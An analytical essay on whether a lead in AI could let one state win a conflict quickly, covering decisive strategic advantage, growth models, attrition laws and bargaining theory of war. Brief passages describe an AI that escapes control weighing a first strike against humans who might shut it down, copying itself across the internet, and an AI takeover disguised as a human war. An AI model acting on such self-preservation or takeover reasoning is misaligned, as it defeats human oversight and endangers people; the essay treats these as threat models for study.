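# First-mover advantage in AI conflict: whether one rapid strike could decide it, and what a long contest would cost

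## What it means to win by acting first

AI conflict means hostilities in which artificial intelligence decides or carries out much of the action. Strategists disagree about what would happen if one side had far better AI. Some expect that side to win outright by acting first, perhaps in a single strike. Others expect the weaker side to survive, retaliate and fight on, so that the rivalry lasts for years. Most scenarios for a quick victory depend on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. No one has built it, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still describe it as "only a theoretical possibility".

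Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are both trying to build advanced AI, and A is six months ahead. A's newest system now does most of the research for its successor. B's intelligence service knows this but little else. Officials in B have to judge whether and when A's lead will let it find B's submarines or cut B's leaders off from their missile crews, and whether A's government would exploit that ability. Officials in A know B is weighing this, and they wonder whether B will bomb A's data centres while it still can. If A expects that attack, it has a reason to act first, and if B expects A to reason this way, B has a reason to act first too.

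Much depends on what the rival believes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things that a rival of the United States in B's position might doubt: that AI can confer such dominance, that the United States is on course to get it, and that it would then use its power to threaten the rival's survival. A rival that is sure enough of all three may attack, even if the dominance it fears is technically impossible. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from IAPS, the think tank where Guest works, treats China's beliefs about American superintelligence as closely related to the truth, though not identical to it, because Chinese espionage is good. China could underestimate the threat or overestimate it. Influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, which could make Beijing slow to become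 alarmed. But Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts took the success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the private company DeepMind, as a measure of American state power.

### Building first, striking first, winning outright

Arguments about A and B often combine three claims: that one side will build the capability first, that one side will use it first, and that the side that uses it first will win outright. But a side could build the capability first without being the first to use it, or use it first and still not win outright.

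A first-mover advantage is what a party gains by developing or deploying a capability before its rivals. The United States had one from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s, when it alone had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, but it did not use it to attack the Soviet Union. Several hawks, including senior officers, wanted to do so, but the idea never got past a strategy exercise, according to the history in the essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. A party can also lose its lead before using it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a rival may catch up by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, if it has the skill to run and improve what it steals.

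A first-strike advantage, by contrast, is how much better a party does in a war if it attacks first than if its enemy does. A party can have this advantage without being the technological leader. In the scenario, B is behind but may have the stronger reason to attack early, because its chances get worse every month.

A first strike can do great damage without winning the war. In *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 session of an online reading group run by the researcher Katja Grace, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year after it had the atomic bomb. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to the German invasion of 1941–42, so losing a few more cities would not have finished it. Nobody can know who was right, but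 the German invasion was itself a first strike that took an enormous amount and did not win the war. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, adds Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and, in his judgement, failed all three times. Iraq fits less well than the others, since the invasion removed the government within weeks, though it did not end the fighting.

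A side could also win without striking. If A could show that it was able to disarm B, the threat alone might make B give in. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives a gentler example, in which a treaty puts advanced AI under one joint international project and punishes any country that defects. The project's leaders would hold a decisive position without having attacked anyone.

### How large a lead

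Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed AGI, and Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many later estimates give much earlier dates.

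The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short because AI could do the research that improves AI, making progress rapid and self-reinforcing. This is called an intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good discussed in 1965. A six-month lead could then matter a great deal, because the better A's systems become, the faster they improve, and the gap widens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places this reasoning at the centre of what it calls the dominance doctrine, the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all the others. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

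Whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest depends on how quickly its system improves. If a system went from human level to superintelligence in hours or weeks, its owner would have no close rival. If that took months or years, several projects could be making the same progress at once, with none far ahead. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* treats the slower path as more likely for systems built like today's language models. Rendall and colleagues think the first stages of the feedback, in which AI helps develop better AI, are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI developers. However, these early stages don't show how fast progress will be in the later ones.

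A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that an intelligence explosion could produce such a lead. He defined it as the "level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Patell and Guest use a version that adds permanence, in which the holder gets what it wants "across all levers of power" and can keep doing so indefinitely. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* says the holder need only be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, but must also plausibly be willing to do so. On that definition, a pathogen that would kill 99 percent of humanity might give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to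 a democracy.

It makes sense to separate ability from willingness, as Bostrom did. If the definition of a decisive advantage included willingness, American restraint in the early Cold War would be evidence that the United States had no such advantage, even though it may have had one and chosen not to use it. B also needs intelligence about A's machines to judge A's ability, and about A's leaders to judge its willingness.

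Mateusz leaves open whether some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive advantage, but he doubts that the United States can get such an AI in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the investment. He notes that a country could also come out of the race with a lesser advantage, enough to bargain harder or to win a war eventually, with heavy losses.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

Both states in the scenario have nuclear weapons, which makes it harder to win by acting first. Katzke and Futerman (2025) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation to give a decisive military advantage.

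Second-strike capability is the ability to survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. A disarming strike, also called a splendid first strike, is a first strike that removes this ability. Most plans for a disarming strike are counterforce plans, which target missiles, submarines, bombers and command posts, rather than countervalue plans, which target cities and industry. A decapitation strike is a counterforce attack on the leaders who would order retaliation and the networks that would carry the order.

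*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* divides deterrence into three requirements. Leaders must be alive and willing to order a second strike, weapons must survive to carry it out, and the strike must damage something the attacker cares about, which missile defences or mass shelters might prevent. An attacker needs to block only one of these, but must block it almost completely. If B has 300 warheads and A destroys 99 percent of them, the remaining three can still destroy three cities. Under Patell and Guest's test, A must reduce the expected harm to itself below the level it would regard as disastrous, so the threshold depends partly on how much loss A's leaders will accept.

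A pre-emptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to attack, while a preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Most writers class Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai as pre-emptive, whereas its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive. In an AI conflict, B would be acting preventively if it bombed A's data centres because A would be unbeatable next year, and pre-emptively if it launched because it thought A's missiles would fly tonight. Writers on AI often use the words interchangeably, which obscures a difference in how much time there is to avert the attack. There is time to talk a government out of a preventive attack, through inspections, promises or a show of restraint, but a government contemplating pre-emption may have only hours. An intelligence explosion would narrow this difference,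 since the rival's future strength and its readiness to strike could arrive in the same few weeks.

### Who is fighting whom

The main case is conflict between states, where the vocabulary of nuclear strategy applies most directly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash frame the problem around two motives for war, securing the benefits of AGI for oneself and denying them to a rival.

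In the second pairing, an AI system that has escaped control faces the humans who built it. Rendall and colleagues describe the same trap that A and B are in. Humans fear that the AI will gain an advantage over them, the AI expects humans to try to shut it down, and both may have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. Bostrom describes the opening move as humanity's one advantage over machines, but he is referring to design, since people choose the conditions in which the first such system is created. An AI system has no missile silos and could copy itself across the internet, so a disarming strike would have to reach every copy.

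Conflict between AIs gets less attention. One participant in Grace's reading group imagined a dominant AI discovering a secret project to build a dangerous competitor. He thought the dominant AI would sabotage or contain the competitor by interfering with its hardware, without attacking any people. That would look more like police work than war, but only because he assumed one side was already far ahead.

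Real conflicts might be harder to classify. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting in the same group, suggested that an AI takeover could look from the outside like a world war between human factions, one of them advised on strategy by an AI. The dominance doctrine also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will keep control of it. Amadori and colleagues contrast this with an extinction doctrine, whose adherents agree about the technology's speed and power but expect its builders to lose control of it. If those adherents are right, A could defeat B and then be defeated by its own AI.

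### A quick end or a long contest

The dominance doctrine predicts that the leader would neutralise its opponents' defences quickly and with little harm to itself. It would then shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by force, after which no one could challenge it.

In the other outcome, the conflict continues. Mateusz considers several ways a race might go if neither the United States nor China gains a decisive lead. AI progress might stall, or tensions might rise while neither side dares to strike first. In the second case, the rivalry could resemble the Cold War, with proxy wars, displays of power and a risk of all-out war, possibly more destructive than any before it. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, is meant to stabilize such a rivalry. A long contest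 can also begin with a strike meant to avoid it, if A destroys most of its targets but B keeps fighting. Bystanders, the people, firms and states harmed by a conflict they are not party to, have the most at stake in which of these happens.

No one has attempted a disarming strike with advanced AI, so all the evidence is indirect. Theoretical arguments show which assumptions lead to a quick victory, and formal models state those assumptions explicitly so that others can check them. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the race between the US and China as a series of strategic interactions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which deterrence can hold between nuclear powers but fails in a race to AGI, largely because the model assumes that the winner dominates the loser so completely that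 a second strike is impossible. A sceptic can reject that assumption without disputing the math. Technical analysis and tests can examine it directly, for instance by assessing whether sensors could track submarines well enough, though tests can only cover existing hardware.

War games and simulations show how people or AI models behave under invented conditions. One crisis in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a set of simulated nuclear confrontations between AI models, has a limit of 15 turns and a briefing that says the side to strike first "will likely survive and dominate". Because that claim is built into the briefing, the models' choices can show how they respond to it but not whether striking first gives an advantage. Past wars provide evidence from real conditions, but no one in them had anything close to superintelligence. Expert opinion does not settle the question either. *The Artificial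 General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, contains differing views on whether AGI will overturn the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive capabilities available to more actors.

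## Why a large enough lead might settle a conflict at once

The argument that a large lead in AI could bring a quick victory has four premises: the leader is far ahead at the time of the conflict, it can quickly turn better AI into usable force, its rival cannot counter that force in time, and the leader chooses to use it. If any of these premises is false, the leader may still gain a great deal from its lead, but the rivalry continues.

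Someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 24 percent chance. Believers in a fast intelligence explosion would call those figures too low, because a large enough lead makes it more likely that A can build new weapons quickly and that B can't stop them.

### How a lead of months could grow

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that if rivals are months apart and the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence takes weeks, the leader will complete it before anyone else begins.

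Aschenbrenner applied similar reasoning to states in *Situational Awareness* (2024), citing the 1991 Gulf War to show what better technology can do. He estimated that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. For a three-month lead to equal 25 years of ordinary progress, AI would have to do research a hundred times faster than people do now. At ten times the speed, three months would equal two and a half years of progress, and few wars between major powers have been decided by a gap that small.

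If capability doubles at a steady rate, a fixed lag between two sides gives a fixed ratio between their capabilities. Suppose B follows exactly the same path as A, three months behind. If capability doubles every six months, A will always be about 1.4 times as capable as B.

The ratio of A's capability to B's grows only if the growth rate rises. In one simple formula, capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so a six-month doubling is followed by one of three months and then one of six weeks. If B is L months behind, its capability is proportional to 1/(T − t + L), and the ratio is 1 + L/(T − t). The table uses a lag of three months and sets A's capability at 1 a year before T.

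| Months before T | A's capability | B's capability | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 3.4 | 7 |

In this example, B improves faster every month and stays exactly three months behind A, yet it goes from nearly matching A's capability to having a seventh of it. With the six-month lag from the scenario, the ratios of A's capability to B's would be 1.5, 3 and 13.

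Growth can't continue to infinity, so it must slow at some point before T, and then the gap closes. If A stopped improving half a month before T, when it was seven times as capable as B, it would be four times as capable six weeks later and twice as capable a month after that. B would catch up three months after A stopped. A would have only those three months to use its lead, unless it used the lead to stop B's programme.

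The formula treats capability as a single number, which it is not, and assumes that B neither steals from A nor sabotages it. It also assumes that the growth rate is proportional to capability, but the growth rate could instead be proportional to capability raised to some power β. If β is 1, the result is the 1/(T − t) formula, and if β is 0, capability doubles at regular intervals. If β is negative, progress gets proportionally slower as AI improves, and the ratio between A and B shrinks towards 1. The sign of β depends on whether better AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

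Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* cites a sceptical analysis by Thorstad (2024) and a reply by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025). It also cites Brundage and Werner (2025), who argue that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. That would make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it, especially since a follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's, a technique called distillation. But AI might also find more efficient ways of training AI, and those gains may not depend on more chips or data. IAPS thinks chip production and algorithms can still improve by many orders of magnitude. That is a reason to expect an intelligence explosion to go far once it starts, but it isn't evidence of how fast the explosion would go.

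### How large the lead is now

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, claimed in spring 2026 that the American lead over China in frontier models had shrunk from more than a year to two or three months, despite export controls on chips. It gave no source for the figure. If the figure is right, the three-month lag in the table is close to China's actual lag.

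The article also argues that AI is a continuous technology, with no single threshold that gives anyone a decisive advantage. There probably is no such threshold, but a large enough lead could still be decisive. The growth in the table is also continuous, and it leaves A seven times as capable as B. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might not be able to dominate one at level 29, but it might dominate one at level 15.

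A gap measured in months between model releases leaves out much of what would matter in a conflict. It doesn't count systems that a company or government keeps to itself, and an intelligence explosion might begin with one of those. It also doesn't count how many copies of a model each side can run. IAPS notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. If A can run ten times as many copies of the same model as B, it can have ten times as many artificial researchers and weapons designers at work.

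The gap also partly reflects how easy it is to copy the leader in peacetime. If A stopped selling access to its best models, B could no longer distil them and might fall further behind. B could still try to steal the models' weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and the two authors thought it very unlikely that a company could reach level four or five within a few months. A could use its own AI to find and repair weaknesses, but nobody yet knows whether advanced AI will help attackers or defenders more.

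B can also slow A down. Sabotage or a missile strike could stop work at a data centre almost immediately. So A has to keep its lead despite copying, theft and attack until that lead becomes large, which is much easier over three weeks than over three years.

### From better AI to usable weapons

The most direct way to turn a lead into victory is a "wonder weapon". Mitre (2025) used the term in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The testimony drew on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, also of the research organisation RAND. His example is an AGI so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyber defences that a single attack, which he calls a splendid first cyber strike, completely disables the enemy's ability to strike back by cyber means. He asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory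 announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans.

Cyber weapons fit the argument well because they need no factories, so A could go from a better model to a better weapon in days. However, Mitre's example rules out only retaliation by cyberattack. B would still have its missiles, which would be much harder to disable.

Mitre's second problem weakens the case for his first. He told the senators that, in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it first. Adoption can be slow. According to The Cipher Brief, the American military can take more than a year to certify vendors and models, several times as long as the lead the article credits to the United States. A government that feared for its survival could waive these procedures, but it would then be using an untested system in the most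 dangerous operation it had ever attempted.

Physical weapons take longer to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe (2023), who doubt, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that a country can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast AI could help to make them. AEI's *The Future of War* says that current technology cannot mass-produce stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, and that a war between the United States and China could soon leave both relying on older systems. In the 2026 war with Iran, according to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, the American-led coalition quickly used up high-end munitions that had taken years to stockpile and will take years to replace.

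A superintelligence might design weapons that are far easier to make, but it would still have to build and test them. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that a new weapon may need a lot of power and many physical experiments, and may still fail when soldiers first use it. If A's lead lasts three months and its new factories take two years, B will have had the same designs for most of those two years.

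### Quality against numbers

Even a much better weapon can lose to a larger number of worse ones. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, illustrates this with two aircraft from 1945. According to ScienceBlog's account of the report, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, Germany's Me 262 jet was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller plane, but three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage.

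The calculation uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. Each side loses aircraft at a rate equal to the number of enemy aircraft multiplied by how effective each one is. Extra aircraft add firepower and also give the enemy more targets to destroy. The strength of a force therefore equals the effectiveness of each aircraft multiplied by the square of the number of aircraft, so a force with three times as many aircraft matches one whose aircraft are nine times as effective.

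ScienceBlog gives a hypothetical example of 300 superb autonomous fighters against 950 simpler drones, with the same ninefold difference in effectiveness per unit. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. If both sides fight to the end, the drones lose about 646 to destroy all 300 fighters, and about 304 drones survive.

Those losses would be ruinous with crewed aircraft, but robots are cheaper. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, three robots cost less than two-thirds as much as one J-20. A rival with worse AI and more factories might afford the bigger force and still spend less. The Cipher Brief reports that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations, so it may have a greater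 capacity to mass-produce weapons even though its AI models are probably behind.

The square law overstates the advantage of large forces because it assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy throughout the battle. If terrain or short range forces them into separate duels, Lanchester's linear law applies, and the weaker side needs nine times as many aircraft. Neither law accounts for reinforcements or retreat. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, combines Lanchester's laws with other models, including equations for exchanges of missile salvoes.

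The RAND analysts suggest that a ninefold edge may be about the most any side can get against a sophisticated peer. They base this on wars between humans, and people who expect superintelligence will expect a larger edge. Under the square law, B could match even a hundredfold edge with ten times the numbers. But if A found a flaw in the software that all B's drones share, it could disable the whole fleet at once, however many drones B had.

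### Whether the target can respond in time

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the advantages of moving first with AGI are real but smaller than people assume. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) distinguishes between the smarter decisions AGI might make than humans and the faster ones.

Weisiger uses game theory to argue that smarter decisions can't guarantee victory. Competent enemies avoid being predictable. Suppose A can attack along one of two routes, B can defend only one, and B chooses by tossing a coin. A's AI will meet the defended route half the time, however intelligent it is. Weisiger concludes that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of its battles. He cites Germany's conquest of France in 1940, which relied on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would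 come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AGI might have picked the best available gamble, but it could still have lost.

This works only if the coin toss stays secret and there are only two routes. An AI that reads B's communications would know which route is open, and one that invents a new weapon may have found a third. Randomising protects B from being outguessed among options that both sides know about, but it does much less against an option B has never considered, such as a wonder weapon.

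Weisiger also expects an early military AGI to have blind spots, since today's AI can solve difficult problems and then fail at basic ones. B would look for blind spots to exploit. It would probably find some in a long war, but a two-day campaign might end before it found any.

Weisiger argues that speed may not be decisive because every innovation prompts countermeasures, as in Ukraine. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, likewise said that drones gave neither side a decisive edge there partly because each quickly copied the other. In a war between peers, new systems also draw so much fire that few last long, so A's advantage would depend on how fast it could replace its losses. Automation well short of AGI can already provide much of the speed, so B would have some of it too. Weisiger expects AGI to widen the gap between advanced and backward militaries much more than the gap between two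 advanced ones.

He thinks AGI is most likely to far outperform humans in cyberspace, but says it would have no reliable way into air-gapped systems, which are physically disconnected from outside networks. The Stuxnet worm crossed such a gap to damage Iranian centrifuges, but the attack took long preparation and targeted one kind of equipment. Doing the same to every important system in a country at once would be a far larger task.

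B could also use AI to hide. The RAND report describes "fog-of-war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite is overhead. ScienceBlog relays a mathematical argument that this could defeat even a very capable opponent, because combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem and no known method can solve every large case quickly. This argument is fairly weak, since good approximate answers to NP-hard problems are often easy to get and an attacker may not need a perfect one. The RAND report also makes a simpler and stronger argument, that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it doesn't have.

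The report also presents a fairly optimistic view of cyber defence. Attackers now need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, but AI could write software with far fewer flaws. B would benefit only if it had replaced its old software before A attacked, and attackers can also try to compromise an AI that guards a network. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), by RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller, recommends that the United States make its AI sector more resilient instead of relying on an all-out race for a first-mover advantage.

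Weisiger mostly considers what AGI would add to armies like today's. His argument is strong against the claim that the first country with AGI could quickly defeat another great power on the battlefield. It is weaker if A has a superintelligence far ahead of anything B has, because his evidence comes from contests in which each side could eventually understand what the other was doing. Even then, anyone who expects a quick victory has to explain how A would get that far ahead before B reacted, and how A would deal with B's nuclear weapons.

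### Whether the leader would use its advantage

A government with a decisive advantage might not use it. Bostrom gave several reasons why human leaders might hold back, including caution about risk, disagreement among themselves and uncertainty about whether they had the advantage. He thought an AI would be less subject to such limits. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* quotes Eisenhower objecting to a preventive nuclear war on the grounds that there "aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets".

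IAPS distinguishes a decisive advantage, which makes the leading side almost certain to achieve its aims, from an overwhelming one, which lets it achieve them while losing almost nothing. A leader with only a decisive advantage might decide that disempowering its rival isn't worth it. A confrontation would draw resources away from the leader's own rapid growth and end any gains from trade with the rival. If some of the rival's warheads survived, the leader could also lose several cities.

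Whether A threatens or attacks also depends on the kind of weapon. A threat can be enough only if A can reveal the capability and still use it, as with nuclear weapons. Some capabilities work only while they are secret. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of a hidden drone swarm, and most cyber weapons are similar, because B would repair the flaw they exploit once it knew about it. A cannot get its way by revealing such a weapon, so it has to attack or give up the advantage.

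The same essay predicts that an actor willing to dominate the world will take the first workable opportunity, because a rival might catch up while it waits for a better one. In the earlier example, A's sevenfold lead disappeared in three months, and a cautious government could take that long to decide whether to act.

IAPS considers whether the United States could bind itself in advance by writing into its AI's specifications that the system must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build another AI without that rule. IAPS doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. China would also have to believe the rule was real and that nobody could remove it.

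All of this assumes that A's government is still in charge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion, which would make a lead large, also makes people more likely to lose control of the leading system. In that case, one state's AI might have a decisive advantage, but no state would. Faster growth lets A gain more but leaves it less time to check that its AI will do what A wants.

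A leader that won the war could still struggle to govern the defeated country. Weisiger notes that the United States did not fail in Afghanistan and Iraq for lack of military power. He expects AI to make governing a defeated country harder in one respect, because people who suspect that every friendly message is machine-made propaganda may become more hostile to an occupier. A leader that wanted to govern its rival would have to deal with this problem, though one that only wanted to destroy the rival's AI programme could perhaps ignore it.

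### Getting ahead without a sudden jump

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher, argued in 2016 that a decisive advantage does not require a fast takeoff or a sudden breakthrough. Someone could build up that advantage gradually as AI spread through the economy and took over more of its work.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has examined a peaceful version, in which one country outgrows the rest. Suppose A and B have equal economies, and AI raises A's growth to 30 percent a year while B continues at 3 percent. After ten years, A's economy is about ten times as large as B's. If growth accelerates as AI and robots build more AI and robots, the 1/(T − t) formula applies to whole economies, and a country with a slight initial lead could end up producing nearly all of the world's output. It could then outspend every rival on weapons without having attacked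 anyone.

This route avoids some of the objections to a wonder weapon, since A has years to build factories and train its forces. But B can use those years to buy or copy A's technology, form alliances, or attack before it falls too far behind. The more clearly A's growth points to future dominance, the stronger B's reasons to do so.

Having the best AI models may also not be enough to have the fastest economic growth. The Cipher Brief argues that the economic benefits go to whichever country spreads AI through its industries first, and it reports that China adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. A country with slightly worse models but much more electricity and machinery could still outgrow its rivals.

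A larger economy does not by itself remove a smaller rival's deterrent. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons still make attacking it extremely dangerous.

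## When striking first pays, and whether a long rivalry can survive it

### What a settlement has to offer

A state as weak as North Korea can deter attack because an attacker would lose more in a war than it could gain. The political scientist James Fearon analysed this kind of calculation in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things both sides value, so there should usually be a peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one, and one of his answers is a large first-strike advantage.

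Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, which could be territory, influence or control over how AI develops. If A attacks first, it wins the whole prize with probability p. If B attacks first, A wins with a lower probability, q. Whoever wins, A loses an amount a by fighting and B loses an amount b, both measured as shares of the prize.

A can expect p − a from attacking first, so it will accept a peaceful share only if the share is at least that large. B can expect 1 − q − b from attacking first, so it will keep the peace only if A's share is no more than q + b. A settlement therefore exists only if p − a ≤ q + b, or p − q ≤ a + b, which means the first-strike advantage (p − q) must be no larger than the two sides' combined losses from the war (a + b).

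| p | q | Cost to each side | Least A will accept | Most B will allow A | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Possible |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Impossible |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Possible |

When striking first raises A's chance of winning only from 0.4 to 0.6, the two sides can settle on anything close to an even split. When it raises that chance from 0.1 to 0.9, each side wants three-quarters of the prize to stay peaceful, and no division can give both that much. Raising the cost of war to half the prize makes a settlement possible again, even though striking first still improves the chance of winning by the same amount.

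A fast new weapon can therefore cut a rivalry short in two ways, by widening the gap in the odds (p − q) or by reducing the attacker's losses in winning. A disarming strike would do both. Retaliation has the opposite effect, and Fearon, writing thirty years later in the volume from Perry World House and RAND, expects it to remain possible after AGI arrives. Since p − q can never exceed 1, a settlement always exists if the two sides' combined losses from fighting equal or exceed the value of the whole prize.

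But the costs are shares of the prize, and superintelligence could make the prize much bigger. If the prize became four times as large while the value of a lost city stayed the same, the costs in the last row would fall from 0.5 to 0.125 each, and the settlement would disappear. A government that believes it is fighting over permanent control of the world may accept losses that would have deterred it in a dispute over an island.

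The calculation assumes that both governments know the odds. But A may keep its best cyber weapons secret, so B may refuse a settlement it would have accepted had it known how strong A was. Fearon counted such private information as another cause of war.

### Fear of a surprise attack

Two sides can end up fighting even when both would prefer a settlement. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

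The bargaining example shows how little fear it can take to start a war. Suppose A and B split a prize worth 1 evenly, whoever attacks first has a 0.6 chance of winning it all, and each side loses 0.15 by fighting. Peace gives A 0.5, attacking first gives it 0.45, and waiting until B attacks gives it 0.25. A prefers peace, but if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that B is about to attack, it does better by attacking first. B faces the same calculation, and whatever either side does to prepare will alarm the other.

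With odds of 0.9 and 0.1 and costs of 0.5, the threshold is only 11 percent. The high cost of war makes a settlement possible, but the large first-strike advantage makes it fragile, and one false alarm could start a war that leaves both sides far worse off. If the odds narrow to 0.6 and 0.4 with the same costs, the threshold rises to 67 percent. Retaliation stabilises a rivalry much better when each side's forces can survive a surprise attack, because then neither side gains much by striking first.

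The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this in a 1990 joint statement, which *The Manhattan Trap* describes as the only formal agreement on strategic stability so far. They said they wanted to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, partly by prioritising weapons that an attacker could not reliably destroy.

Fear also depends on what each side can find out. In the Perry World House and RAND volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Transparency would help B if its fears were mistaken, but not if it showed that A was a few weeks from being able to disarm it.

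### Attacking before it is too late

A state can have a reason to attack even if it is sure that nobody plans to attack it this year. Suppose B now has a 50 percent chance of winning a war and would suffer losses equal to 15 percent of the prize's value, so fighting is worth 35 percent of the prize to B. By next year, A's AI will have reduced B's chance of winning to 10 percent. B would then lose more by fighting than it could expect to gain, so A will be able to take everything.

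Suppose also that a tenth of the prize's value comes from this year and the rest from later years. Even if A gives B everything this year, B can count on only 0.1 by waiting, so it attacks now. A might sincerely promise to be generous later, but B cannot hold A to the promise once A is stronger. Patell and Guest cite Robert Powell's 2006 work for the general result that a shift in power can make bargaining break down even when both sides have complete information, so better spying would not solve this problem.

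If B's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent, waiting could be worth as much as 0.37 to B, and A could offer B enough to keep the peace. The danger comes from the size and speed of the coming shift in power, so B may have little reason to attack a rival that is well ahead but no longer gaining.

*The Manhattan Trap* uses this reasoning against people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If they are right, America's rivals have good reason to attack the project before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals could fail to see what superintelligence means, but the advocates assume that governments do see it. The project could stay secret, which is unlikely for something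 so large. Or its rivals could expect to win the race, but then the race is close and the United States might lose it.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that B might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber operations or conventional weapons rather than nuclear ones, hoping to keep the war limited. These milder options could make an attack more likely, since B might expect less retaliation. But B would need to do lasting damage, because an attack that delayed A by only three months would leave B facing the same decline and an enemy with strong reason to retaliate.

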